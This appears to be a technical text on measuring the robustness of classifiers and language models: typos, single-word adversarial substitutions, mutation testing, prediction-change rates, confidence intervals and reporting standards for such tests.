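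Typos seem to affect classification less than reasoning. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested three families of models on several tasks. When the task was to classify whether one sentence follows from another, the Qwen models were almost unaffected at a 10% typo rate, and even the OLMo models, which mainly handle English, lost less than 10 points at 70%. On math problems, Qwen's accuracy fell from about 40% to about 27% at the highest rate. A plausible reason is that a sentence often contains several clues to its class, while a math problem may depend on every word.

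More capable models still lose accuracy when text contains typos. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), keyboard typos lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy on reasoning problems from 90.8% to 81.5%. The older GPT-4o's accuracy fell slightly less, from 87.8% to 79.8%. When GPT-5.4 used its thinking mode, which reasons at length before answering, its accuracy fell from 90.5% to 75.8%. Inserting filler words had almost no effect, so the models handle extra text better than misspelled words.

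The writing system also determines how small a typo can be. Korean combines two or more letters into one block for each syllable, so changing one letter changes the whole block. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B on Korean exam questions, and both lost more accuracy to letter-level typos than to missing spaces. Results for English typos may not apply to other languages.

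### Single words that flip many predictions

Random changes test how a classifier handles accidental errors, whereas an attacker would look for the words most likely to change the prediction. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, noticed that many successful attacks on text classifiers changed only one word, and that the same words kept appearing. Inserting "online", for example, repeatedly made a classifier label business news as technology news.

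They define two measures. A word's flip capability $\kappa$ is the share of correctly classified sentences whose prediction changes when that word replaces one of the existing words. One successful position is enough. A classifier's resistance $\rho$ is

$$\rho = 1 - \text{average } \kappa \text{ over all words in the vocabulary}$$

Suppose a vocabulary has only three words. "Dull" can flip three of four reviews, "online" can flip one and "table" can flip none. Their $\kappa$ values are 75%, 25% and 0%, which average 33%, so $\rho$ is 1 − 33% = 67%.

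Measuring this exactly means trying each of about 30,000 words in every position. For a news item of 43 words, that is about 1.3 million changed texts. Xu and colleagues reduce the work as follows:

1. Hide one word of the sentence and run the classifier.
2. Calculate the gradient, which shows how the probability of the correct label would respond to small changes in the numbers that represent the hidden word.
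3. Use the gradient to estimate the effect of putting each vocabulary word there, without running the classifier again.
4. Repeat for every position and sort all the substitutions by their estimated effect.
5. Run the classifier on the most promising substitutions, and stop after a set number of failures in a row.
6. Try words that have already flipped many other sentences with the same label, again stopping after repeated failures.

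The search can miss some flips, so it may underestimate $\kappa$ and overestimate $\rho$.

Xu and colleagues also did the full calculation for BERT, a language model from 2018. It took 197 hours on one graphics card for news topics and 115 hours for film reviews. They found that 95% of the words in the vocabulary could each flip at least 6.5% of the news items and 12.4% of the reviews. The most powerful 0.1%, or about 30 words, could flip as many as 38.7% of the news items and 49.4% of the reviews.

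In the MIT News article *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*, Chandler (2025) describes the last result differently, writing that the top 0.1% of words account for almost half of all flips in some applications. That doesn't follow from the measurements. The average word could flip about 16% of the film reviews ($\rho$ was 83.8%), so even if each of the 30 top words could flip every review, they would account for less than 1% of all successful combinations of word and review.

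Neither measure accounts for whether the correct label changed. Replacing "superb" with "dreadful" in a short review should flip the prediction, but the flip raises $\kappa$ for "dreadful" and lowers $\rho$. A perfect classifier would therefore score below 100% by an unknown amount.

Xu and colleagues deal with this problem in their attack on a classifier by trying the 50 most powerful words in different positions and preferring sentences that read naturally and stay close to the original meaning. These attacks succeeded on 82.7% of the news items that BERT had classified correctly and 93.5% of the film reviews. Human judges thought that 87% of the changed news items and 93% of the changed reviews kept their label, so most of the successful attacks caused real classification errors.

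The remedy is to retrain the classifier on changed sentences with their original labels. In half of each training batch, the program replaces one word with the word that would do the most harm, as estimated from the gradient. The other half mixes unchanged sentences, random replacements and words typical of other classes. The table shows the results for BERT.

| Data | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
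|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 82.7% | 33.7% | 93.7% | 94.3% |
| Film reviews | 93.5% | 61.8% | 87.7% | 87.5% |
| Shorter film reviews | 82.1% | 68.8% | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Hate speech | 92.1% | 64.4% | 94.5% | 93.7% |

Retraining clearly helped and cost little accuracy, but more than 60% of attacks still succeeded on three of the four data sets. With DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, it made no difference to attacks on the first set of film reviews. (Chandler gives the improvement on news topics as 66% to 33.7%. The 66% is for a classifier retrained with random replacements, not for the original.)

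The retraining may also teach the classifier to ignore real changes of meaning. If the program replaces "superb" with "dreadful" and keeps the label "favorable", the label is now wrong. After retraining on film reviews, $\rho$ reached 99.8% on the training data, so almost no single-word replacement could change a prediction, even when it should have. On the test data, $\rho$ was 83.1%. Accuracy on ordinary test reviews hardly changed, but it doesn't measure whether the classifier responds to a change in one decisive word. A developer should also test the retrained model with negation and opposites.

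### Image and text changes in the same benchmark

Some models take both an image and a sentence as input, so a tester can alter either one and compare the results. Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift*, applied 17 image operators and 16 text operators to 12 models. Most of the image operators came from ImageNet-C. The text operators included typos, word changes and whole-sentence rewrites, for example into the passive voice.

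They conclude that the models are more sensitive to image changes than to text changes. That is mostly true for retrieval, where a model matches pictures with captions. On one collection, image changes lowered the BLIP model's score by 9.2% and text changes lowered it by 3.9%.

But the order reverses for visual entailment, in which a model classifies a picture as supporting a sentence, contradicting it or doing neither. The table shows the share of its original accuracy that each of three models lost.

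| Model | Image changes | Text changes |
|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 4.5% | 8.6% |
| TCL | 4.3% | 8.2% |
| METER | 4.2% | 8.4% |

(Qiu and colleagues print 8.3% for ALBEF under image changes, but their own accuracies give 4.5%.)

These averages depend on which operators are in the list. ALBEF lost 17% of its accuracy under the six character operators, 5% under the five word operators and 2% under the five sentence operators. A benchmark with only typos would make the model look much more sensitive to text than to images, and one with only rewritten sentences would make it look less sensitive. ALBEF's accuracy was 80.20% under five text operators, from extra punctuation to the passive voice, so some of those operators may have changed little or nothing that the model could detect.

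The severities aren't comparable either, because the five levels of image noise and the five levels of typos are separate scales, just as those for blur and darkening were. Qiu and colleagues also filtered the text changes but not the image changes. A program compared each changed sentence with the original, made a new version if the meaning had changed too much, and dropped the sentence after 100 failed attempts. As a result, some of the most damaging text changes were never tested on the models.

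Ten volunteers checked samples of both kinds and judged that 99% of the pictures and sentences still belonged together. This is good evidence that the changes rarely destroyed the match. It doesn't show that the changes were equally severe, since people can match a blurred picture to its caption even when the blur hides a detail that visual entailment depends on.

The benchmark is still useful for comparing models under the same changes, or for finding which typos or kinds of blur harm a given model most. To compare images with text, a tester would need a common scale of severity. The tester could have people do the same task, then choose levels of blur and misspelling that slow or mislead them equally.

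## How the share of changed predictions is calculated

Suppose a tester makes three changed copies of each of 200 test inputs, which gives 600 input mutants. All the changes are label-preserving, so each mutant has the same correct answer as its original. The classifier gets 180 of the 200 originals right, an accuracy of 90%. It predicts a different label for 60 of the mutants than it did for their originals.

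| Prediction for the original | Mutants | Same label | Changed to the right label | Changed to a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (180 inputs) | 540 | 498 | – | 42 |
| Wrong (20 inputs) | 60 | 42 | 10 | 8 |
| Total | 600 | 540 | 10 | 50 |

### Four rates for changed inputs

In the formulas below, $x_i$ is one of $n$ inputs, $y_i$ is its correct label, and $x_{ij}$ is one of its $m$ mutants. The classifier predicts the label $f(x)$ for input $x$, and $R$ is the set of inputs that it labels correctly before mutation. $1[\ldots]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Here $n$ = 200, $m$ = 3 and $|R|$ = 180.

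The prediction-change rate is

$$\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} 1[f(x_{ij}) \neq f(x_i)] = \frac{60}{600} = 10\%$$

Calculating this rate doesn't require correct labels. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues tested commercial sentiment classifiers on unlabeled tweets about airlines. When they swapped two neighboring characters, Microsoft's classifier failed on 5.6% of the tweets, Google's on 10.2% and Amazon's on 10.4%. But the rate counts every change as a failure, including the 10 mutants in the example where the classifier corrected its own mistake.

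The right-to-wrong rate counts only the inputs that the classifier originally gets right:

$$\frac{1}{m|R|}\sum_{i \in R}\sum_{j} 1[f(x_{ij}) \neq y_i] = \frac{42}{540} = 7.8\%$$

The prediction-change rate is lower when only mutants of correctly classified inputs are counted, because the classifier changes its answer more often on mutants of inputs it gets wrong. It changed its answer for 18 of the 60 mutants of misclassified inputs, or 30%.

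The accuracy drop is the accuracy on the originals minus the accuracy on the mutants:

$$\frac{180}{200} - \frac{498 + 10}{600} = 90.0\% - 84.7\% = 5.3 \text{ points}$$

The same figure comes from (42 − 10)/600, since each correction cancels one new mistake. This cancellation can hide a lot of instability. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) compared language models with compressed versions of themselves. In most cases the accuracies differed by 2% or less, though 5% or more of the answers could differ.

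Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's accuracy drop by AlexNet's, which gives the relative corruption error. With $E_{s,c}$ as the error rate under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, it is

$$\text{Relative } CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} (E_{s,c} - E_{clean})}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} (E_{s,c}^{AlexNet} - E_{clean}^{AlexNet})}$$

JPEG compression raised ResNet-50's error rate from 24% to about 47%, and AlexNet's from 44% to 61%. ResNet-50 still made fewer mistakes, but it lost 23 points of accuracy compared with AlexNet's 17, so its relative corruption error was about 132%. An inaccurate model has less accuracy to lose, which makes its drop look smaller.

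The last measure is the share of inputs with at least one failure:

$$\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} 1[f(x_{ij}) \neq y_i \text{ for at least one } j]$$

The table doesn't contain enough information to calculate the share of inputs that fail at least once. If the 42 failures come from 14 inputs that fail with all three mutants, the share is 14/180, or 7.8%. If they come from 42 inputs that fail once each, it is 42/180, or 23.3%. If every mutant had the same independent 7.8% chance of failing, the expected share would be 1 − (1 − 42/540)³, or 21.6%. A share far below 21.6% means a small group of inputs causes most of the failures, and the developer should look at what those inputs have in common.

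### The same predictions from changed models

Suppose the tester instead keeps the 200 inputs unchanged and makes three model mutants, $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$. They happen to produce the same 600 predictions as before, and each misclassifies 14 of the 180 inputs that the original model classifies correctly. $M$ is the number of mutants, here 3, and $C$ is the number of classes, here 10.

The classical mutation score is the share of mutants that the test set kills, where one new mistake is enough for a kill:

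$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k} 1[f_k(x_i) \neq y_i \text{ for at least one } i \in R] = \frac{3}{3} = 100\%$$

Ma and colleagues divide by all the mutants here, without taking out the equivalent ones as DeMillo did.

Their own class-based score uses $K_k$, the number of classes in which mutant $k$ makes at least one new mistake:

$$\frac{1}{MC}\sum_{k} K_k$$

If the three mutants make mistakes in four, five and six of the ten classes, the score is 15/30, or 50%. The same 42 mistakes could give a score as low as 10% if each mutant's mistakes all fell in one class, or as high as 100% if each mutant made mistakes in all ten.

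Ma and colleagues' average error rate counts the mistakes themselves:

$$\frac{1}{M|R|}\sum_{k}\sum_{i \in R} 1[f_k(x_i) \neq y_i] = \frac{42}{540} = 7.8\%$$

This is the same arithmetic as the right-to-wrong rate, with changed models in place of changed inputs.

The killing score belongs to a single input. It is the share of mutants that give the input a different label than the original model does:

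$$KS(x_i) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k} 1[f_k(x_i) \neq f(x_i)]$$

An input whose label changes under two of the three mutants has a killing score of 67%. The average killing score over all 200 inputs is 60/600, or 10%, the same as the prediction-change rate.

DeepMutation++'s *Robustness Analysis* uses the killing score to find inputs on which a model is fragile. One experiment used 200 mutants of an LSTM that classifies film reviews. Attacks on the original model took an average of 1.18 rounds to succeed on the 100 reviews with the highest killing scores, and 16.38 rounds on the 100 with the lowest. DeepMutation++ also calculates a killing score for each part of a review by altering the network's internal state at that point 100 times.

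*Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2018) uses the same formula under the name "label change rate". The paper applies it to spotting doctored images, the task described earlier, but alters the model instead of the image.

*TEASMA* gives an example in which the three scores differ widely. Four MNIST images show a 3, a 5, another 3 and a 7. One mutant misclassifies the first two images, and another misclassifies all four. The classical score is 100%. The class-based score is (2 + 3)/20, or 25%, and it cannot exceed 30% because the images cover only three of the ten digits. The average error rate is 75%.

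The average killing score over a test set is low even for good test sets, because most inputs kill few mutants. Humbatova and colleagues graded full test sets this way and got scores from 5.9% to 33%. A reader who mistook these for classical mutation scores would think the test sets were very poor.

Kim and colleagues report that no definition of a kill is generally accepted, but that the class-based score was most closely related to fault detection in *TEASMA*'s experiments, where a fault is a group of similar misclassified images. The relationship was usually curved and differed widely between networks, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that the test set finds half the faults. None of these formulas accounts for chance differences between training runs, which the statistical kill is designed to do.

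### Reweighting the operators

A rate over several operators is a weighted average, and the weights can decide which of two models comes out ahead.

Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark ImageNet-P consists of short sequences in which a photograph changes slightly from frame to frame. The flip probability is how often a model's prediction changes, and the flip rate is that probability divided by AlexNet's. The table compares two standard networks under brightness changes and shot noise, the grain that comes from light arriving in separate particles. The last two rows are weighted averages of the first two. Lower values are better.

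| | VGG-19 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 76% | 73% |
| Brightness | 74% | 78% |
| 80% noise, 20% brightness | 75.6% | 74.0% |
| 20% noise, 80% brightness | 74.4% | 77.0% |

Both rows use the same two networks. ResNet-18's predictions change less often than VGG-19's if noise makes up more than 57% of the mix, and more often if it makes up less.

Dividing by AlexNet's result also affects how much weight noise and brightness changes each get in the average. AlexNet changed its prediction 30.06% of the time under shot noise but only 4.89% under brightness changes. Without the division, the rates are 22.8% and 3.6% for VGG-19 and 21.9% and 3.8% for ResNet-18, so the noise figures dominate the average. ResNet-18 then has the lower average whenever noise makes up more than 18% of the mix. When noise makes up between 18% and 57%, the two ways of averaging give different results for which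 network is steadier.

The weights should reflect how often each change occurs where people will use the classifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness with such real-world frequencies, but their benchmark gives its operators equal weight because nobody knows the frequencies. Testers who don't know them should publish the rate for each operator so that readers can apply their own weights. *NoisyMix* (2022), which presents a training method that uses noise, reports the method's average flip probability with and without the noise operators. Readers can then see how much of the improvement comes from changes that resemble the noise used in training.

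A mutation score also depends on whether the mutants are pooled or the scores are averaged across operators. Suppose a test set kills 45 of 50 mutants from one operator and 2 of 10 from another. Pooling the mutants gives 47/60, or 78%, while averaging the two operators' scores gives 55%. According to *DeepMetis*, DeepCrime averages over operators, so every operator counts equally, however many mutants it has. DeepMutation's formulas pool the mutants.

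### Other ways to move the number

The share of changed predictions depends on how heavily the model is mutated, so a rate is hard to interpret unless the severity of the mutation is reported with it. Wang and colleagues inverted the activation of some neurons in an MNIST model and measured how often its predicted labels for ordinary test images changed. The rate was 1.28% when they inverted 1% of the neurons, 3.06% at 3% and 3.88% at 5%. For a CIFAR-10 model, the rate rose from 2.20% to 7.28% as the share of inverted neurons went from 0.3% to 0.7%.

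The share of changed predictions depends on which prediction each frame's prediction is compared with. The flip probability formula in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) uses the prediction for the previous frame. Hendrycks and Dietterich do this for most changes but compare noisy frames with the clean original. Suppose a model labels a clean picture "cat" and the next three frames "dog". Comparing neighboring frames gives one change out of three, while comparing each frame with the original gives three out of three.

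Making more mutants per input doesn't systematically raise or lower the prediction-change rate, but it can only raise the share of inputs with at least one failure. If each mutant has an independent 7.8% chance of failing, that share grows from about 22% with three mutants to about 56% with ten.

**Invalid mutants.** Suppose 30 of the 600 mutants no longer show what the original showed, and the classifier changed its answer for 20 of them. Removing all 30 lowers the prediction-change rate from 60/600, or 10%, to 40/570, or 7.0%. Removing mutants that are identical to their originals raises the rate. If the operator left 200 of the 600 inputs unchanged, the rate among the other 400 is 60/400, or 15%.

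Filtering out model mutants can also change the result. According to *TEASMA*, DeepMutation++ discards mutants whose accuracy is below 90% of the original model's, and then those that misclassify more than 20% of the inputs. If four mutants have error rates of 2%, 4%, 6% and 40%, the average is 13% before filtering and 4% after the filter removes the last one.

The share of changed predictions depends on the number of classes. Suppose the 200 inputs are pictures of animals, and 24 of the 60 changes are from one breed of dog to another. If the tester merges the breeds into one class, "dog", the share falls from 10% to 6%. A classifier that guesses at random changes its prediction half the time with two classes and 90% of the time with ten.

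The number of classes affects the accuracy drop too. With two classes, a wrong answer that changes always becomes right. All 18 changed wrong answers in the example would then become right, and the accuracy drop would be (42 − 18)/600, or 4.0 points instead of 5.3. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* points out that with four options, a wrong answer that changes at random has a one in three chance of becoming right.

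### The constant classifier

A program that labels every image "7" never changes its prediction, so its prediction-change rate is a perfect 0%. Suppose the 200 inputs are digits, with 20 in each class. The program labels the 20 sevens and all 60 of their mutants correctly. Its right-to-wrong rate is 0/60, its accuracy drop is zero, and none of the inputs it gets right fails on a mutant. It scores better than the classifier in the example on all four measures, even though it is useless. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) makes the same objection to defining robustness as consistency alone.

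Only a classifier that gives every input the same label can be perfectly stable everywhere. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves this for inputs that can vary continuously. If a classifier labels one input "cat" and another "dog", and the first is gradually turned into the second, the label has to switch somewhere along the way. At that point, an arbitrarily small change is enough to flip it. A useful classifier needs more than one label, so the aim can't be zero changed predictions over all possible inputs.

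Real classifiers can also be steady and wrong, though less obviously than the program that always answers "7". Of the three commercial classifiers that Ribeiro and colleagues tested, Microsoft's had the lowest typo failure rate, but it mislabeled all of their simple test sentences of the type "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", which it should have labeled positive or neutral.

Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, reordered the options in multiple-choice questions and counted a question as flipped if the model's chosen option changed under at least one ordering. Across 41 language models and 12 benchmarks, more accurate models had far fewer flipped questions, with a correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and flipping. This is partly arithmetic, because a question can flip only if the model gets at least one ordering wrong. With four orderings and 95% accuracy,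 at most 20% of the questions can flip.

A question also doesn't flip when a model always chooses the same wrong option. One remedy for flipping presents each question in two opposite orders and combines the answers. It removed about a third of the flips, but Ok and colleagues found that it did so partly by making the model choose the same wrong option every time.

Testers can solve the constant-classifier problem by reporting accuracy on both the originals and the mutants alongside the rate of changed predictions. The example's classifier is 90.0% accurate on the originals and 84.7% on the mutants, while the constant program is 10% accurate on both. A tester who wants a single number can use the share of inputs for which the classifier labels the original and every mutant correctly. This share is between 69% and 83% for the example's classifier, depending on how the failures are spread across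 the inputs, and 10% for the constant program.

If one class is much more common than the others, accuracy needs to be reported separately for each class. On Ouyang and colleagues' mostly positive Amazon reviews, a program that always answers "positive" would have high overall accuracy and a change rate of zero, even though it would get every negative review wrong.

Label-changing operators also expose a constant classifier, because its answer stays the same when it should change. Ok and colleagues' experiment includes this check, since they compare the content of the chosen option across orderings rather than its letter. If they compared letters, a model that always answers "A" would appear never to change its prediction. Comparing content shows a change on every question, because each ordering puts a different option under that letter.

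### Confidence intervals

The 200 inputs are a sample, and another 200 would have given a somewhat different rate. If a classifier fails on one blurred copy of a photograph, it will probably fail on another, so the other copies add little new information. It is a common mistake to ignore this and calculate the uncertainty as if the 600 mutants were independent observations.

The solution is to treat each input as one observation. Let $d_i$ be the share of input $i$'s mutants for which the prediction changed, and $\bar d$ the average of these shares over all inputs. The standard error, which measures how much the rate would typically vary from sample to sample, is

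$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i}(d_i - \bar d)^2}$$

and an approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the rate. The table applies this to the prediction-change rate of 10%.

| Calculation | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly treating 600 mutants as independent | 1.2 points | 7.6% to 12.4% |
| By input, if 20 inputs change three times each | 2.1 points | 5.8% to 14.2% |
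| By input, if 60 inputs change once each | 1.1 points | 7.9% to 12.1% |

*Please Reach Out* (2026), which tests whether chatbots refer people to professional help, uses this method. The study rephrased each questionnaire item five times and averaged the results within 42 groups of symptoms before calculating the standard error. The formula doesn't assume that all the prompts in a group behave identically, although the paper calls the method conservative for that reason. As the last row of the table shows, the interval is narrow when an input's mutants behave differently.

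*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula that also works when the groups differ in size. On a benchmark of 250 math problems, each in ten languages, the correct standard error was 1.88 times the naive one. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the ratio was 3.05.

The right-to-wrong rate is harder to handle with a formula, because the number of inputs that the classifier gets right also varies between samples. The bootstrap takes care of this by simulating new samples:

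1. Draw 200 inputs at random from the original 200, putting each one back after drawing it. Some inputs will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all three mutants of every input drawn.
3. Calculate the rate for this new sample.
4. Repeat the procedure 10,000 times.
5. Sort the 10,000 rates and remove the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% confidence interval.

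To compare two models, the tester should use the same drawn inputs for both and calculate the difference each time. Models tend to find the same inputs difficult, so much of the variation cancels out. By Miller's formula, if two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, this pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, which is an arithmetic slip.)

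The standard formula and the bootstrap both give intervals that are too narrow when the sample is small. In simulations from *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), standard 95% intervals from 100 independent questions contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals and standard intervals adjusted for groups of related questions also contained it less than 95% of the time. The problem is most obvious when a classifier changes none of its predictions on 20 inputs. Both methods then give an interval from 0% to 0%, even though 20 inputs can't show that the classifier never fails.

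Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead. For 0 failures out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 16%. The Wilson interval requires one yes-or-no result per input, so it suits the share of inputs with at least one failure. In the example, it runs from 4.7% to 12.6% if 14 of the 180 inputs fail, and from 17.8% to 30.0% if 42 do.

Sometimes the inputs themselves are related. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the right grouping depends on how the researchers collected the data or designed the experiment. If a tester picked ten car journeys and took 20 frames from each, the sample consists of ten journeys, and the tester should resample whole journeys. With only ten journeys, the interval will be wide and not very reliable.

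All these intervals describe what would happen with other inputs of the same kind, under the same operators and severities. They don't cover other operators or a retrained model.

### What a report must state

To reproduce a rate, another tester needs to know how the mutants were made and which predictions were counted in the numerator and denominator. The table lists this information for the running example, with invented details where the example gives none.

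| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| What changed | The test images; the model stayed the same |
| Operator and severity | Brightness shift of +20, +40 and +60 on a scale from 0 to 255, clipped |
| Inputs and mutants | 200 images from ten classes, 20 per class; three mutants each, 600 in total |
| Weights | Each severity counts equally |
| Invalid or identical mutants | Two people checked all 600 and found none |
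| Definition of a change | The predicted label differs from the prediction for the original image |
| Counts | 42 right to wrong, 10 wrong to right, 8 wrong to another wrong label |
| Accuracy | 90.0% on the originals, 84.7% on the mutants |
| Inputs with at least one failure | 30 of 180 |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval from a bootstrap over the 200 images |

The counts are the most useful entry, because readers can calculate most of the other rates from them. Miller recommends stating both the number of groups and the number of questions, here 200 and 600. For random operators such as noise, the report also needs to include the seed or, better, the mutants themselves, since another version of the software may produce different noise from the same seed.

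Testers who report results for model mutants should give the rule for counting a mutant as killed, the number of mutants from each operator, how many mutants they discarded and why, and how many times they trained each model. They should also state whether they calculated the score over all the mutants together or averaged it across operators.

Testers should also report how often predictions change without any mutation. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), which measures how compression affects a small language model's decisions, calls this the noise floor. The study measured it by rerunning the uncompressed model with different batch sizes and row orders and counting the changed predictions. If 1% of predictions change between two runs without a mutation, a prediction-change rate of 10% is still clear evidence of an effect, but a rate of 1.2% is not. The study also reports raw counts, a Wilson interval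 and accuracy alongside its prediction-change rate.

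## Whether the share of changed predictions measures robustness

Suppose a classifier changes its prediction for 10% of slightly altered photographs. Its developer may reason as follows:

1. The predictions change under these mutants.
2. So the model is fragile.
3. So it will fail when people use it.

There is good evidence that predictions that change easily are fragile. The evidence that fragile predictions lead to failures in use is much weaker, because it depends on whether the mutants resemble real faults and inputs.

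### Distance to the decision boundary

The link between changed predictions and fragility is easiest to see in a very simple classifier with two classes. It multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, which gives the score

$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

It predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative, so the decision boundary lies where the score is zero. The distance from an input to the boundary is

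$$d = \frac{|s(x)|}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

where $\lVert w \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every input value shifts the score by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma \lVert w \rVert$. The label therefore changes with probability $\Phi(-d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Adding noise with standard deviation $\tau$ to every weight gives the score shift a standard deviation of $\tau \lVert x \rVert$, and the label changes with probability $\Phi(-|s(x)|/(\tau \lVert x \rVert))$.

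Here are two inputs to a classifier with weights 3 and 4 and no constant, for $\sigma$ = 1 and $\tau$ = 2:

| Input | Score | Distance to boundary | Label changes under input noise | Label changes under weight noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 10 | 2.0 | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| (2, −1) | 2 | 0.4 | 34% | 33% |

Changing the input and changing the model give similar results because both depend on how far the score is from zero. The rate measures that distance relative to the size of the change, so doubling the input noise raises the first input's rate from 2.3% to 16%.

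A low share of changed predictions under random noise is weak evidence of robustness to deliberate attacks. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on each pixel moves the image a distance of about $\sigma\sqrt{784}$, or $28\sigma$. Most of that movement is parallel to the decision boundary, and only about $\sigma$ is toward or away from it. An attacker who knows the weights can move the image straight toward the boundary and therefore needs a change about 28 times smaller. These figures are approximate because real networks have curved boundaries, but random changes still tend to miss the most damaging directions.

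### Fragile inputs

DeepMutation++ provides direct evidence that testers can use changed models to find fragile inputs. In the film-review experiment described earlier, attacks on the original model took far fewer rounds for the reviews with the highest killing scores than for those with the lowest. Each round changed the input by a small fixed step, so the number of rounds roughly measures the input's distance to the decision boundary.

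The experiment therefore shows that two ways of estimating this distance agree, which is useful because the killing score doesn't require an attack. But the attack presumably altered the numbers that represent the words, since a word itself can't be changed by a step of 0.001. A review whose label changes after one round of such an attack may still keep its label under any rewording that a person would write.

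Wang and colleagues, who detect doctored images by mutating the model, measured how often mutation changed the labels of different kinds of image. They made 500 mutants of each model by inverting the activation of some neurons, and kept only those with at least 90% of the original's accuracy. The table gives the average share of mutants that changed an image's label.

| Images | MNIST, 1% of neurons inverted | CIFAR-10, 0.3% inverted |
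|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | 1.28% | 2.20% |
| Misclassified, not doctored | 14.58% | 17.95% |
| Doctored with DeepFool | 37.62% | 30.84% |
| Doctored with FGSM | 47.56% | 14.06% |
| Doctored with C&W | 12.07% | 19.77% |

Their explanation is that attackers look for the smallest change that fools the model, so an altered image usually lands just across the decision boundary. In a slightly different model the boundary is elsewhere, so the image falls back on its original side.

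This fits DeepFool, which searches for the nearest point across the boundary. It fits FGSM less well, because FGSM changes the pixels by a preset amount without looking for the smallest change that would alter the prediction. Yet on MNIST, the predicted labels of FGSM images changed more often than those of DeepFool images. Some FGSM images may look so unlike ordinary digits that the model's predictions for them are unstable, however far they are from the boundary.

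Most testers worry more about ordinary mistakes than about attackers, so the rate of changed predictions for misclassified images matters more to them. Wang and colleagues found that if a misclassified image and a correctly classified one are picked at random, the misclassified one has the higher rate about 97% of the time on MNIST and 92% on CIFAR-10. A method that randomly alters the image instead of the model did almost exactly as well.

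For doctored images, though, the better method depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10, changing the model worked better against the JSMA attack (97% versus 88%), while changing the image worked better against an attack built on a substitute model (93% versus 87%).

A high rate is therefore a good reason to have someone check an input, but not to reject it automatically. On CIFAR-10, the best version of the detector at its most sensitive setting caught 90.6% of the misclassified and doctored images, but also flagged 26% of the correctly classified ones. If one image in 100 is doctored and the model classifies the other 99 correctly, the detector flags about 266 of every 1,000 images, and only nine of those are doctored.

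A low share of changed predictions doesn't show that a prediction is correct either. Misclassified MNIST images kept their wrong label in about 85% of the mutants, so counting changed predictions won't reveal those mistakes.

### Predicting which faults a test set finds

Testers who grade a test set rely on a different inference: a test set that kills many mutants should also expose many of the model's real mistakes. *TEASMA* tests this and turns it into a procedure:

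1. Make model mutants by editing the trained model, and discard those that no training image kills.
2. Run the original model on the training data and collect the images it gets wrong. Group similar ones together, and count each group as one fault.
3. Draw many samples of different sizes from the training data. For each sample, calculate the mutation score and the share of faults it detects. A sample detects a fault if it contains at least one image from that group.
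4. Fit a curve that predicts the share of faults from the mutation score.
5. Calculate the mutation score of a new test set and use the curve to predict how many of the faults it will detect.

For one MNIST network, the second step found 2,218 misclassified training images and sorted them into 307 faults. The last step doesn't need labels, because a mutant can count as killed when its prediction differs from the original model's. A developer can therefore judge a test set before paying people to label it.

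The predictions look accurate. Across seven networks and six image collections, including ImageNet, a straight line relating the predicted and actual shares of faults accounted for at least 94% of the variation ($R^2 \geq 0.94$). The typical prediction error was about 9 percentage points, compared with 17 and 18 for two measures of how widely a test set covers the range of possible inputs.

Predictions can be consistently too high or too low even when $R^2$ is high. In an earlier version of the study, with six combinations of network and data, the slope of the line ranged from 0.95 to 1.23. With a slope of 1.23, a test set predicted to detect 50% of the faults actually detects about 62%.

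A more serious problem is that the samples differed in size. A larger sample kills more mutants and covers more groups of mistakes because it contains more images. The two shares would therefore rise together even if mutants were unrelated to faults.

The results for the three ways of calculating the mutation score, also from the earlier version, fit this explanation:

| Score | Does it tend to grow with the size of the test set? | Correlation with faults detected |
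|---|---|---|
| Killed classes | Yes | 0.98 to 0.99 |
| Killed mutants | Yes, but it soon reaches 100% | 0.51 to 0.92 |
| Average killing score of the images | No | Below 0.1 |

The average killing score is the only score that doesn't grow with the size of the test set, and it has almost no relationship with the share of faults detected. *TEASMA* cites this as a reason to avoid that score. It is also a reason to compare test sets of equal size, because the other scores may predict faults only by reflecting size, and a developer can count the images in a test set without making any mutants. It would be much stronger evidence for the class-based score if it still predicted the faults detected by different sets of 1,000 images.

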